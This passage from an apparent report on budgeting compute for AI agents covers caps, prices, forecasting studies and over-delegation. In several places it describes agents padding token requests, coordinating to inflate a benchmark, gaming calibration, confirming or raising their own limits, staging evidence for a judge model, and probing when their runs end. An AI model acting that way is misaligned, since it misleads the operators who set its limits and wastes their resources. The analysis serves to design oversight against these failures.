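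Copies of a model may not need repeated play to inflate their token use together. If one copy reasons that all of them would gain by using 15,000 tokens per invoice, the others may reach the same conclusion independently. An agent that considers only the effects of its own token use would see no benefit in using more, because its use doesn't affect its yardstick. An agent that expects its copies to choose as it does might still use more. Nobody has shown that current agents do this with budgets, but if they did, the yardstick would be too high and there would be no messages between the agents to reveal why.

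### Choosing the reference agents

The operator can make inflation harder by choosing reference agents that gain nothing from a high figure. For example, separate copies of the agent can process a sample of invoices in trial runs that don't affect any working agent's budget. The copies then have no direct reason to inflate their usage, but they will still have the original's wasteful habits. Adding a few agents from other developers could reveal some of that waste, as long as they use the same harness and meet the same quality standard.

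The operator can also use a different statistic. The following table shows the fifth agent's monthly budget under three rules, depending on which of the other four agents inflate their use by 50%.

| Agents that inflate | Average | Median | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 million | 20 million | 18 million |
| Only the one that uses 11,000 | 22.75 million | 20 million | 18 million |
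| All but the one that uses 9,000 | 27.75 million | 30 million | 18 million |
| All four | 30 million | 30 million | 27 million |

One inflated figure has little effect on the median, but three can distort it. Using the lowest figure keeps the budget down as long as at least one agent is honest and efficient. It is therefore the best protection against agents coordinating to inflate their figures, especially if the honest agent comes from another developer or has no stake in the result.

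The drawback is that the lowest figure may come from luck or poor work. Luck largely averages out over a month of 2,000 invoices. Poor work is more serious, because an agent that skips checks would set the standard for all the others. The operator should therefore inspect the invoices processed by the agent with the lowest figure most carefully, and could allow the others 10% more to cover small differences in their work.

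If the operator has only one invoice agent, it can still get a comparison by giving a sample of the same invoices to a second agent. This is much harder for a one-off job such as redesigning the company's accounts system, because the second agent would have to redo most of the job. The operator would also have only one measurement of the compute and money the second agent used, and that could easily be twice what another attempt would use.

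## Setting caps or prices without measuring need

Each way of estimating need is either imprecise or open to the agent's influence, so a sceptic would stop measuring it. The operator can instead cap spending at the most it is willing to lose, or charge the agent for what it uses and let the agent decide what is worth buying.

A fixed cap limits an agent's spending no matter how much it requests. If the operator is willing to lose $100 a month on the invoice job, the agent gets at most $100 worth of tokens a month, whether it requests 30 million or 300 million.

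### Spending caps in firms

In 2026 many firms capped what their employees could spend on AI. Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, as a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Mint reports that by April the company had exceeded its full-year budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to The American Bazaar, employees can go over the cap with permission.

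Willison calculates that an Uber engineer who uses two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay of Uber's American software engineers. He takes this as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber, but the hint is weak because a cap shows only how much a firm will let people spend without asking permission. Uber's chief operating officer has said that the gains were not in line with the increased spending.

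In October 2026 Apple cut the daily AI spending cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was planning further cuts to as little as $100, according to unnamed sources cited in Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*. Some employees said that few people had been using the full $300, so the first cut may have saved little. The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found monthly caps from $250 to around $2,000 per employee, as IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* reports. Firms seem to have little information on which to base these caps. A Boston Consulting Group executive quoted in Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI* says that few companies know yet how to budget for AI.

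*How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*, by Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, gives the most detailed first-hand account, although Databricks, a data software company, also sells the budgeting tool it describes. The company began with a single monthly limit for each engineer. Between 500 and 1,000 engineers hit it every month and had to request an increase. Every increase was permanent, so an engineer who had made one expensive mistake or finished one expensive project kept the higher limit.

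They concluded that one number could not do two jobs. A limit that stops a runaway program within hours has to be small, but a small limit constantly interrupts ordinary work. Databricks therefore split it in two:

- The daily limit is low. An engineer who approaches it gets a message and clicks a button to confirm that the spending is intentional, which raises the limit by one step. There is no approval and no maximum number of confirmations. The limit resets every evening.
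- The monthly limit is high enough that a typical engineer never reaches it. Raising it requires a manager's approval and a specific project, and the increase expires after one, three or six months.

For the invoice agent, the operator might set a monthly limit of 25 million tokens and a daily limit of 2 million. If a fault made the agent reread the same supplier record endlessly, the daily limit would stop it after 2 million tokens instead of 25 million. But on a day when 300 invoices arrived, the agent would need 3 million tokens, and someone would have to confirm the spending above the daily limit.

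Agrawal and colleagues expect only a handful of their heaviest users to hit the daily limit in any month. This is only a forecast, but their diagnosis of the problem that led to the change is convincing and doesn't depend on their product.

### What carries over to agents

All these caps limit people who use agents. A person who reaches a cap can judge whether the work is worth more money and has to answer to a manager for the decision, but an agent may do neither.

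The hard stop also works on agents, because a gateway can refuse an agent's call as easily as a person's. The confirmation works only if the agent can't give it itself. Agrawal and colleagues note that an unattended scheduled program can't click a button in Slack, the messaging service they use, but an agent with access to its operator's Slack account perhaps could. Databricks also runs a job that automatically raises an engineer's daily limit, at most once a day, when spending comes close to it. This saves engineers some clicks, but an agent could raise its own daily limit by spending more, up to the monthly maximum.

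The manager's approval is harder to transfer. If the manager knows only the agent's stated reasons for needing more, the operator is again relying on the agent's request.

Caps also push spending toward whatever they don't cover. SemiAnalysis found workers who did their early drafts in Microsoft 365 Copilot because it didn't count against their token budgets. Uber's cap applies to each tool separately, so an engineer with two tools can spend twice as much. An agent that can start helpers could also spend more if each helper had its own cap, so the operator needs one cap that covers the agent and everything it starts.

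### Why use is a poor guide to value

Some of the firms that now cap spending had earlier encouraged it. Uber ranked its staff by how much they used AI. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard of the 250 biggest users, and some people reportedly left agents running for hours to consume more tokens, according to IBTimes UK. The dashboard disappeared two days after the press reported on it. Meta has since told staff in a memo that it will introduce budgets and automatic alerts for spending spikes, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026).

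The rewards for all this were small. Mint reports that the Amazon ranking employees gamed with pointless tasks was an informal tool built by other employees, and Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether a high count earned much beyond "brownie points". If rewards this small are enough to distort people's use, an operator should be wary of attaching a bigger budget to a high count. By October, Amazon was warning its engineers that treating token consumption as a performance target can raise costs, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026).

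Token use is a poor measure of value even when nobody games it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites data in which ten times the spending came with only about 40% more output, and a more favourable estimate in which output doubled. In its own data, up to two fifths of spending did not vary with the amount of code an engineer submitted that week. Some of that money may have paid for useful prototypes and some for work that engineers threw away, and there is no way to tell which from a token count.

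High spending can be a sign of poor agents. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated software teams that mix developers and agents. The ratio of agent spending to developer spending was highest under pessimistic assumptions about the agents. Under those assumptions, the mixed teams cost less than an all-human team in fewer than half of the scenarios. The paper recommends tracking the total cost per delivered feature, including the cost of bugs that reach users. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is the cost per correctly paid invoice, including the cost of fixing mistakes.

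### Prices and endowments

With a price, the operator lets the agent choose how much to use. Each month the operator gives the agent an endowment, a fixed number of credits, and charges credits for tokens. With 100 credits and a price of 4 credits per million tokens, the invoice agent can buy 25 million tokens. It might use 20 million to process the invoices and 5 million to check the largest ones a second time. If other agents need more capacity and the price rises to 5 credits, the invoice agent can buy only 20 million tokens and will drop whatever it values least, presumably the second check. The capacity goes to agents that value it more, without anyone having to estimate how many tokens the second check requires.

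This works only if credits are worth saving. If they expire at the end of the month and can't be used for anything else, the agent will spend them all, whatever the price. The agent also has to value the same things as the operator. An agent rated on speed will spend its credits on speed and skip checks, even if the operator would prefer the checks.

The agent's endowment of credits is also a budget, since at a fixed price, doubling the credits has the same effect as doubling its cap. A price can guide how each agent uses its share, but the operator still has to decide how large each share should be.

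### Moving the price

Prices must also respond to demand to direct capacity to where it is worth most, and this lets agents manipulate them. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who allocates a resource over many rounds within a total budget. The standard method keeps a "shadow price" for the budget, which rises when agents use the budget too fast and falls when they use it slowly. Each round, the resource goes to the agent whose stated value is highest after subtracting the shadow price of what it would consume.

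An agent can exaggerate its value to win the current round, or understate it to reduce consumption and lower prices in later rounds. In one simulated setting, a single agent drew on one budget and all the others drew on a second. When the single agent understated its demand, the others won more often and their budget ran down faster. This raised their shadow price, which favoured the single agent.

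Dai and colleagues combine three remedies. The first is a payment that removes the gain from exaggerating in the current round. The winner pays

payment = shadow price of its own consumption + the best competing claim, net of that competitor's consumption

For example, suppose the shadow price is 4 points per million tokens. The invoice agent values a slot at 80 points and would use 5 million tokens, which cost 20 points, so its net value is 60. A rival values the slot at 60 points and would use 2 million tokens, so its net value is 52. The invoice agent wins and pays 72 points, which is its token cost of 20 plus the rival's net value of 52, and gains 8. If the slot were worth only 70 points to the invoice agent, an honest report would give it a net value of 50 and it would lose to the rival. It could win by claiming 80, but it would then pay 72 points for something worth 70.

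The payment doesn't stop an agent from misreporting to influence later prices, so the planner also keeps the shadow price fixed within each period. An agent then has to misreport throughout the period to have much effect on the next price. Finally, in about one round per period, the planner picks an agent and a price at random and sells to that agent only if its report is at least that price. Any false report therefore risks an immediate loss, because the agent might pay more than the resource is worth to it or miss a chance to buy it for less.

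With these rules, near-truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. In the best version of the scheme, the total value lost compared with a perfect allocation in hindsight grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so running the scheme four times as long roughly halves the average loss per round. No planner can improve on that rate in general, even with honest agents.

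They tested a simpler version on small neural networks that learned their reporting strategies over 1,000 repetitions of a 1,000-round game. Across five settings, standard methods without payments achieved between 52% and 82% of the best possible value, and the full scheme achieved between 81% and 89%. In the setting with two budgets, payments alone reached 92.6%, compared with 89.3% for the full scheme, although reports were slightly less truthful. The objection to responsive prices is therefore sound, but payments seem to fix most of the problem, and the protection against agents influencing later prices may lose more value than it adds.

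This fix works only if the payments matter to the agents, as with any charge, and the proof assumes that agents care less about later rounds than about the current one. A very patient agent might still give up something now to get cheaper tokens later, much as it might under the ratchet effect.

### The cost of a budget that is too low or too high

How much this matters depends on what a wrong budget costs. In the table below, an unpaid invoice costs the company $5 in late fees and clerical work (an invented figure), and a million tokens costs $2.80, based on El-Ramly's example prices.

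| Monthly cap | Invoices left unpaid | Cost of unpaid invoices | Spare tokens | Cost if the agent uses them up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million | 500 | $2,500 | 0 | $0 |
| 18 million | 200 | $1,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 20 million | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 25 million | 0 | $0 | 5 million | $14 |
| 30 million | 0 | $0 | 10 million | $28 |

A generous cap is clearly right here, because being a million tokens short leaves 100 invoices unpaid and costs $500, while a spare million costs at most $2.80. By the reasoning behind Weitzman's formula, the operator should keep raising the cap until the chance that it is enough reaches (500 − 2.80) / 500, or about 99.4%.

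But $2.80 covers only the tokens. An agent with 10 million spare tokens could start work that nobody assigned, send messages that other people have to answer, or change records that someone has to correct. If the operator expects each spare million to cause another $500 of trouble, the best cap falls to about the median of what the job might need. The case for a tight cap therefore depends much more on what the agent can do with spare tokens than on their price.

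A low cap also does less damage to some kinds of work than to others. If the relation between spending and output cited in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* also held for one engineer over time, halving the engineer's spending would reduce output by about 10%. That is a big assumption, since the data compare different engineers. For the invoice agent, halving the tokens would halve the number of invoices it handles.

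### The estimate behind every cap

An operator can set a cap without knowing how much an agent needs. If a clerk who earns $30 an hour would take five minutes per invoice, and the job is therefore worth $5,000 a month to the company, the operator could cap spending at that amount. But at $2.80 per million tokens, $5,000 buys nearly 1.8 billion tokens, about 90 times what the agent needs, so the cap would prevent a ruinous bill but do almost nothing to limit waste.

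Any tighter cap depends on an estimate of need. To set a monthly limit that typical engineers never reach, Databricks had to know roughly what those engineers spend. Rules of thumb contain an estimate too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has suggested that developers use tokens worth at least half their salary. In the simulations in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, the best teams often spent less than that when agents were weak, bugs were expensive or projects moved slowly, and more when the opposite was true.

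A rough estimate is often enough to set a cap. If the operator knows only that processing the invoices takes between 10 and 30 million tokens, a cap of 30 million wastes at most $56 a month. Spending an hour arguing about the agent's request would cost more than the $28 at stake. A rough cap is also safe when a person can raise it within minutes, because a cap that is too low then causes a short delay instead of leaving many invoices unpaid.

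Rough estimates aren't good enough when agents share a fixed total. Suppose five agents each need 20 million tokens and share 100 million, which the operator can't increase. If one agent gets 30 million, the other four are short 10 million in total, and 1,000 invoices go unpaid. The surplus now costs $5,000, compared with $28 when the operator could buy more tokens.

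## Whether present agents pad their requests or misjudge them

When several agents share a fixed supply of tokens, the operator can't always grant the invoice agent the 30 million it requests. How the operator should adjust the request depends on why it is too high. Suppose the agent honestly expects to use 30 million tokens, but its past forecasts have averaged 1.5 times its actual use. The operator can calibrate the forecast by dividing it by 1.5, and grant 20 million. The same correction should work next month, because an agent that is merely mistaken has no reason to change its forecast in response.

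An agent that pads its requests does so for a reason, and it can adjust to the operator's correction. Once it learns that the operator divides by 1.5, it can ask for 45 million to get 30 million. It can also use up any surplus, which makes its past forecasts look accurate. The operator then needs a signal that the agent can't influence, such as the invoice count. Calibration takes little effort and outside measures often take more, so it matters whether present agents pad their requests or misjudge them.

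### Forecasts made before the work starts

The most detailed evidence on token forecasts comes from Bai and colleagues' tests of eight models on SWE-bench Verified. Token use was hard to predict, since a model's most expensive attempt at a repair cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest. Human estimates of how long a repair would take were often misleading about token use too. Of the problems experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

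Because of this variation, even someone who knew a model's average use on every problem would typically misestimate a single attempt by about 30%, according to a rough calculation from the twofold gap. Over 2,000 invoices, such errors would mostly cancel out, so chance alone can't explain why the invoice agent's monthly request is 50% too high.

The researchers then asked each model to estimate how many input and output tokens it would use in each phase of the work. The model could inspect the program and run existing tests first, but it could not make the repair. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for only about 15% of the variation between problems, which is enough to flag some expensive jobs but not to set a budget for one.

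All eight models tended to underestimate their token use, especially for input tokens, where the forecasts stayed within a narrow range even as actual use rose into the millions. Rereading probably explains part of this, because it makes token use grow faster than the number of steps. The invoice agent in the earlier example uses 10,000 tokens for a four-step invoice and 18,000 for a six-step one. If it predicts four steps but takes six, it underestimates the steps by a third and the tokens by 44%.

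The models forecast better when their instructions included a worked example, which ended with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens. When the researchers removed it, most models no longer reliably followed the instruction to forecast. The two that did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, guessed even lower than before, and their correlations with actual use fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. An operator could therefore try showing the agent how many tokens some past jobs used.

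Forecasting also uses resources. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on its forecast as on the repair, and Sonnet 4.5 spent 32% as much. Two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the repair.

The instructions did not reward high or low forecasts, and the forecasts had no effect on any budget. The errors are therefore good evidence of misjudgement, but they don't show whether the same models would pad their forecasts if they gained from it.

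### Forecasts made during the work

An agent that is halfway through a job should be able to estimate what it still needs better than one that hasn't started. Lin and colleagues tested this with five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They recorded each model working on a task. Then they replayed the recording up to each step, added a summary of the resources used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or say that it could not succeed within a stated limit.

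A range counted as a hit if the actual remaining use fell inside it. The researchers also scored each range's width, to discourage wide ranges. If an agent will use another 10 million tokens, a range of 8 to 12 million scores 0.6, while a range of 5 to 15 million scores zero.

The four kinds of task were SWE-bench repairs, questions that required several searches (Search-R1), box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban) and a simulated supply business with limits on money, time and storage (Warehouse).

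| Task | Ranges that contained the actual use | Score for recognising hopeless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 6.5–44.3% | 21.2–52.0% |
| Search-R1 | 0–36.5% | 0–30.9% |
| Sokoban | 8.8–46.4% | 16.0–79.9% |
| Warehouse | 17.3–50.2% | 55.7–62.8% |

Each cell gives the worst and best of the five models. In 19 of the 20 model-task pairings, more than half of the ranges missed. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 had the most hits but a lower overall score than Opus 4.7, which suggests that it often hit by giving wide ranges.

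The score for hopeless tasks combines how often a model's warnings were right with how many of the failing cases it caught. The Warehouse scores are worse than they look, because the researchers made half of the targets there unreachable. A model that called every target impossible would have scored about 67%, more than any of the five models.

Models also recognised failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This may explain why some of the models Bai and colleagues tested used so many tokens on problems they couldn't solve. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was under half a million.

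Even a late warning can save money. If the operator had stopped each run as soon as the model called it impossible, failed runs would have used 28–64% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The share of successful runs would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the warnings were false. But these models lost nothing by giving a warning, and an agent that wanted to keep working would have a reason not to give one.

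Most of the models' estimates of remaining need were too low, as were most of their forecasts before the work. The question may have contributed to this, because the models had been given the limit, and a range above it would have contradicted their own judgement that the task was feasible.

Training reduced some of these errors. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the puzzles. Its accuracy at distinguishing feasible cases from hopeless ones rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it learned from correct examples. Further training with a reward for tight, accurate ranges brought the share of hits to 47%, up from 10.5% before any training. Training with the reward alone failed because the model learned to call everything impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. On a new kind of task, trained models kept only 17–36% of their score on the old one. Calibrating an agent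 on invoices is therefore unlikely to improve its forecasts for software repairs much.

### Forecasts that are too high

Newer evidence shows that honest forecasts can also be too high. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes they would take on each of 222 tasks, then timed them on the same tasks with no limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast was too long for 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but their median actual times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively.

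These agents gained nothing by overestimating, so a high forecast isn't proof of padding. Operators can also no longer safely assume that honest mistakes are usually underestimates. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times its actual runtime for both short and long tasks, so an operator could remove most of this bias by dividing them by three.

However, runtime and token use are different quantities, and these agents are newer than the ones in the token studies, so either difference could explain the change in direction. Older models could also greatly underestimate time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), GPT-4o reported afterward that 10-minute tasks had taken 30 seconds. An operator should therefore measure the bias for each agent and each resource rather than assume its direction.

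Models also misjudge how to divide a budget between tasks. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six leading models several problems and one shared budget. In tests without tools and with a moderately tight budget, an equal split worked better than the model's own division for three of the six.

Comparing an agent's forecast with its later use may not reveal an error in the forecast if the agent fills the time it gets. In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for the full time requested. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of that time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 such runs on tool-use tasks. Near the end of the run, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job in 11 of them, and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. The longest time requested for a task was typically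 16 times the shortest, but the extra time raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks.

These agents were following instructions, so this isn't padding. But if an operator grants an agent 30 million tokens and tells it to use them fully, it may use all 30 million even if the job needed only 20 million.

### When the agent can ask for more

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes an experiment in which a larger budget did benefit the agent. GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench repairs with a budget of 50,000 tokens. A running counter showed the tokens left and warned that the task would fail if they ran out. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Scoring the agents on how few tokens they used made no visible difference either.

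Ramp then gave the agent a tool for requesting more tokens. The agent never used it in over 5,000 turns, even though running out meant failing the task. An agent eager to pad its requests would have had a strong reason to use it.

The result was very different when Ramp made the agent choose, at the token limit, between extending its own budget and stopping. The agent approved the extension 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the wording presented the options neutrally.

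Neither figure is clear evidence of padding. Stopping meant abandoning the task, so an agent trying only to finish would also choose to continue. The agent also never had to state how many tokens it needed. The 18-point gap shows that the wording of the question can change a request considerably. Requiring every agent to submit a budget request is closer to the forced choice than to the optional tool, so the zero should give operators who do this little reassurance.

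The zero may also be out of date. Astra's close control of its runtime suggests that newer agents can track a limit, at least when they have a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite a public investigation of agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, that probed when their runs would end. An agent that investigates its limits may be more likely to try to extend them.

### A second model as judge of the request

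Ramp next gave the decision to a separate model, which it calls the controller. When the working agent reached its limit, the controller received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run, but not the agent's assessment of its progress.

The controller scored 1 point for approving a run that later succeeded and nothing for approving one that failed. Refusing scored half a point either way, so approving had the higher expected score only if the chance of success was above one half. Ramp tested six models on 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. Always approving, always refusing or tossing a coin would each get about 50% right.

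| What the controller knew | Correct decisions, worst and best model |
| --- | --- |
| The state of the work | 49–67% |
| Also that about half of such runs succeed | 52–62% |
| Also a colleague's correct advice | 64–100% |
| Also a colleague's wrong advice | 6–52% |
| Also the true chance of success for this run | 100% |

With 100 decisions, chance alone can easily move a result by 5 points. The four models that decided correctly 49% to 56% of the time when judging from the state of the work were therefore indistinguishable from guessing. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, at 65%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 67%, clearly did better. All six decided correctly when they knew the true chance of success, so they could do the arithmetic but lacked a good estimate of that chance.

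Ramp's own table does not support its claim that four of the six controllers approved in almost every case. A controller that nearly always approved would be right on almost all the runs that deserved more tokens and wrong on almost all the others. GPT-5.4, for example, was right on 58% of the runs that deserved more tokens and 40% of the others, so it approved 59% of all runs. The same calculation gives approval rates between 53% and 59% for all six models. The table therefore shows that the controllers struggled to tell promising runs from hopeless ones and had at most a slight preference for approval.

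The effect of bad advice matters more for budget requests. GPT-5.4 Mini got 98% right with correct advice and 6% with wrong advice, so it mostly followed the advice. An agent's argument for a larger budget is also advice, and the agent has an interest in the answer. An operator who uses a second model as a judge should therefore withhold that argument from the judge, as Ramp did.

Even when its argument is hidden, the agent still influences the rest of the evidence by choosing which files to change and which tests to run. Haiku seemed to give weight to whether the agent had tested its work, so an agent could make its progress look better by running more tests. A judge would be more useful if the operator also gave it an outside measure, such as the number of invoices still unprocessed.

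Ramp sells spending-control software, so its conclusion that control belongs outside the agent suits its business. The low accuracy of its controllers doesn't, because it suggests that moving the decision to another model isn't enough to make it a good decision.

### The seller's interest in a larger bill

An agent may also use too many tokens because the company selling them profits when it uses more. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that can choose how much computing a model does before it answers.

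In their example, a provider can answer a set of questions with 70% accuracy at an average cost of 25 cents, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. It charges 25% more than its costs. A user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, so the extra 20 points are worth 40 cents and cost 75 cents to produce. The cheaper mode is better overall, but the provider earns about 6 cents from it and 25 cents from the expensive one.

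Competition doesn't fix this if the rival is weak enough. After paying for the expensive mode, the user is still 55 cents better off than with no answer, while the rival's best offer would leave the user only 37.5 cents better off. The first provider therefore keeps the customer and sells more computing than the answer is worth.

The researchers also simulated such markets using the measured accuracy of small open models on mathematics, science and general questions. By their measure, the markets were up to 19% inefficient. They assumed the 25% margin and the value of a correct answer, so the figure shows that the problem could be substantial but doesn't measure how large it is in practice.

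They propose an auction in which each provider offers a quality and a price. The user picks the best offer and pays the value of the chosen provider's answers minus the net value of the second-best offer. In the example, the first provider would choose the cheaper mode and receive 90 cents. The combined gain to the user and the provider would rise from 80 cents to $1.15, although the user's gain would fall from 55 cents to 50.

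The seller has this motive, but the agent may not share it. If the seller sets a model to reason longer than the invoices require, the agent may correctly forecast that it will use 30 million tokens. Neither calibration nor a scheme that rewards honest requests can help, because the forecast is already accurate. If the model is openly available, the operator could run it on its own machines at different reasoning settings and check whether it processes the invoices just as well with fewer tokens.

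### Reports that benefit the agent

Since none of the token forecasts affected a budget, evidence on whether the stakes matter has to come from other kinds of reports.

The agents tested by Zhou and colleagues inflated their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 when it could help them get selected. But even with nothing at stake, their second answer differed from their first by an average of 0.185. A single inflated report could therefore easily be mistaken for ordinary variation, and the inflation is clear only in the average of many reports. An operator probably can't tell from one request for 30 million tokens whether the agent is padding.

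*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents state their preferences under several rules for matching them with partners. The agents mostly told the truth under two rules that make lying pointless. Under two others, lying can get an agent a better match. Agents that knew everyone's preferences seemed able to lie to their own advantage under one of these rules, but their lies often left them worse off under the other. Present agents may therefore try to exploit a budget rule and do it badly, so a request could be both padded and misjudged.

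Tests of confidence and preferences don't measure how agents request tokens, and Ramp's agents didn't ask for tokens even when they needed them. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an agent names an amount, receives it and benefits from the surplus. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to treat forecasting errors as misjudgement when the forecast has no consequences, and to suspect padding when it determines the budget.

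### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same agent the same tasks with different stakes. They would first run each of 200 tasks several times without a limit, using separate copies of the agent, to measure how many tokens it uses. Fresh copies would then inspect each task and state how many tokens they need under each of three rules:

1. The number has no consequences.
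2. The number becomes the agent's budget. The task fails if the tokens run out, and any surplus goes back to the operator.
3. The number becomes the agent's budget, and the agent can spend any surplus on a second task that also counts towards its score.

The second rule is necessary because a careful agent will ask for a reserve if running out means failure. Comparing only the first and third rules would count that reserve as padding. Here is what the results might look like for the invoice agent, with invented figures:

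| Measurement | Tokens | Change from the row above | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual use | 20 million | | |
| Forecast without consequences | 17 million | −3 million | Misjudgement |
| Request when surplus goes back | 22 million | +5 million | Reserve |
| Request when the agent keeps the surplus | 30 million | +8 million | Padding |

In this example, the agent pads by 8 million tokens, although its request is 10 million above its actual use. An operator who compared only the request with the bill would miss that the agent's underlying forecast was too low.

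The test needs many tasks because single answers vary so much. If the difference between an agent's requests for the same task under two rules has a standard deviation of 50%, 200 tasks give the average difference a standard error of about 3.5%, which would be small enough to detect padding of 10%. The researchers should also try several wordings, since Ramp's agents changed their answers with the wording, and none should hint that asking for more is a good idea.

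They should run the test on two versions of the agent. One would only read the rules, as most agents do today. The other would first train on many tasks under the third rule, so it could learn whether large requests raise its scores. If only the trained version padded, operators could mostly rely on calibration for agents that had never trained with budgets they could influence.

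## How much work an agent creates for itself

An agent can get a larger budget without requesting a specific number of tokens, by submitting a plan that contains more work. An operator who would question an unexplained request for 30 million tokens may accept a list of 12,000 subtasks, because each one sounds useful and the operator can check that the total adds up.

The count looks like evidence of need because bigger jobs usually do have more parts. But it also depends on how finely the agent divides the job. Suppose the invoice agent handles each invoice in four subtasks of 2,500 tokens, which makes 8,000 subtasks and 20 million tokens a month. If the operator grants 2,500 tokens for every subtask on the list, an agent that lists six per invoice gets 30 million. It can add the other two in several ways:

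| Method | Example for one invoice | Tokens the agent actually uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finer splitting | List finding, opening and comparing the supplier record as three subtasks instead of one | About the same |
| Extra checks | Check the total twice more | More |
| Helper agents | Brief a helper to look up the supplier, then review its answer | Usually more |
| Repeated attempts | Do two of the four subtasks again | More |

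Finer splitting leaves the agent with about 10 million spare tokens. The other methods use some or all of the extra tokens, so the bill later seems to justify the plan. Any of these methods can also be the right way to work, so an operator can't forbid all added subtasks. An unclear scan, for example, may need a second reading.

### Parkinson's officials

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay in The Economist, Parkinson (1955) observed that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion." His example is an elderly lady with nothing else to do, who can spend a whole day sending a postcard that would take a busy man three minutes.

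*Parkinson's Law* gives two reasons why government offices grow regardless of how much work there is. Officials want subordinates rather than rivals, and they make work for each other. The growth starts when an official feels overworked, and the book version adds that it doesn't matter whether the overwork is real.

Parkinson's best-known evidence is the British navy. According to *Org's Ogre*, Time's review of the book, the navy's capital ships fell from 62 to 20 between 1914 and 1928, while the officials who administered it rose from 2,000 to 3,569. The number of officials per capital ship rose from 32 to 178. One case doesn't establish a law, and a smaller fleet may have needed more administration for other reasons. Still, agents could make work for each other without wanting subordinates, because every helper needs an assignment and another agent has to read its report.

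### Fifty helpers for a simple question

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a research system in which a lead agent divides up a question and starts helpers to search in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early versions started 50 helpers for simple queries. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and others kept searching after they had found enough.

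The company concluded that agents are bad at judging how much effort a task needs, so it wrote rules into their instructions. A simple factual question should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might take two to four helpers with 10 to 15 calls each, for a total of at most 60. Complex research might take more than 10 helpers.

Anthropic says the rules help keep agents from putting too much effort into simple queries, but gives no before-and-after figures. The lead agent also decides how complex a query is. If it benefited from a larger team, it could label a simple question as complex, much as hospitals recorded costlier diagnoses. An operator could prevent this by having the user or a separate program choose the label.

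A large team of agents is sometimes worth having. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while agents in general used about four times as many. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at judging how much effort a task needs.

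### How often agents start helpers they don't need

More recently, *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 166 tasks in areas such as course management, online shops and academic research. For each task, the researchers wrote a plan for which helpers the agent should start and when. The plan called for no helpers in 77 tasks and at least one in the other 89.

They define two error rates:

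over-delegation rate = share of the 77 tasks in which the agent started a helper anyway

under-delegation rate = share of the 89 tasks in which the agent started none

Neither rate counts a helper that only makes plans. The table below shows the results when each model could choose among six specialist helpers and a planner. The last column compares each model's success rate on all 166 tasks with its success rate when working alone.

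| Model | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Change in success rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | −21.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 0.0 |
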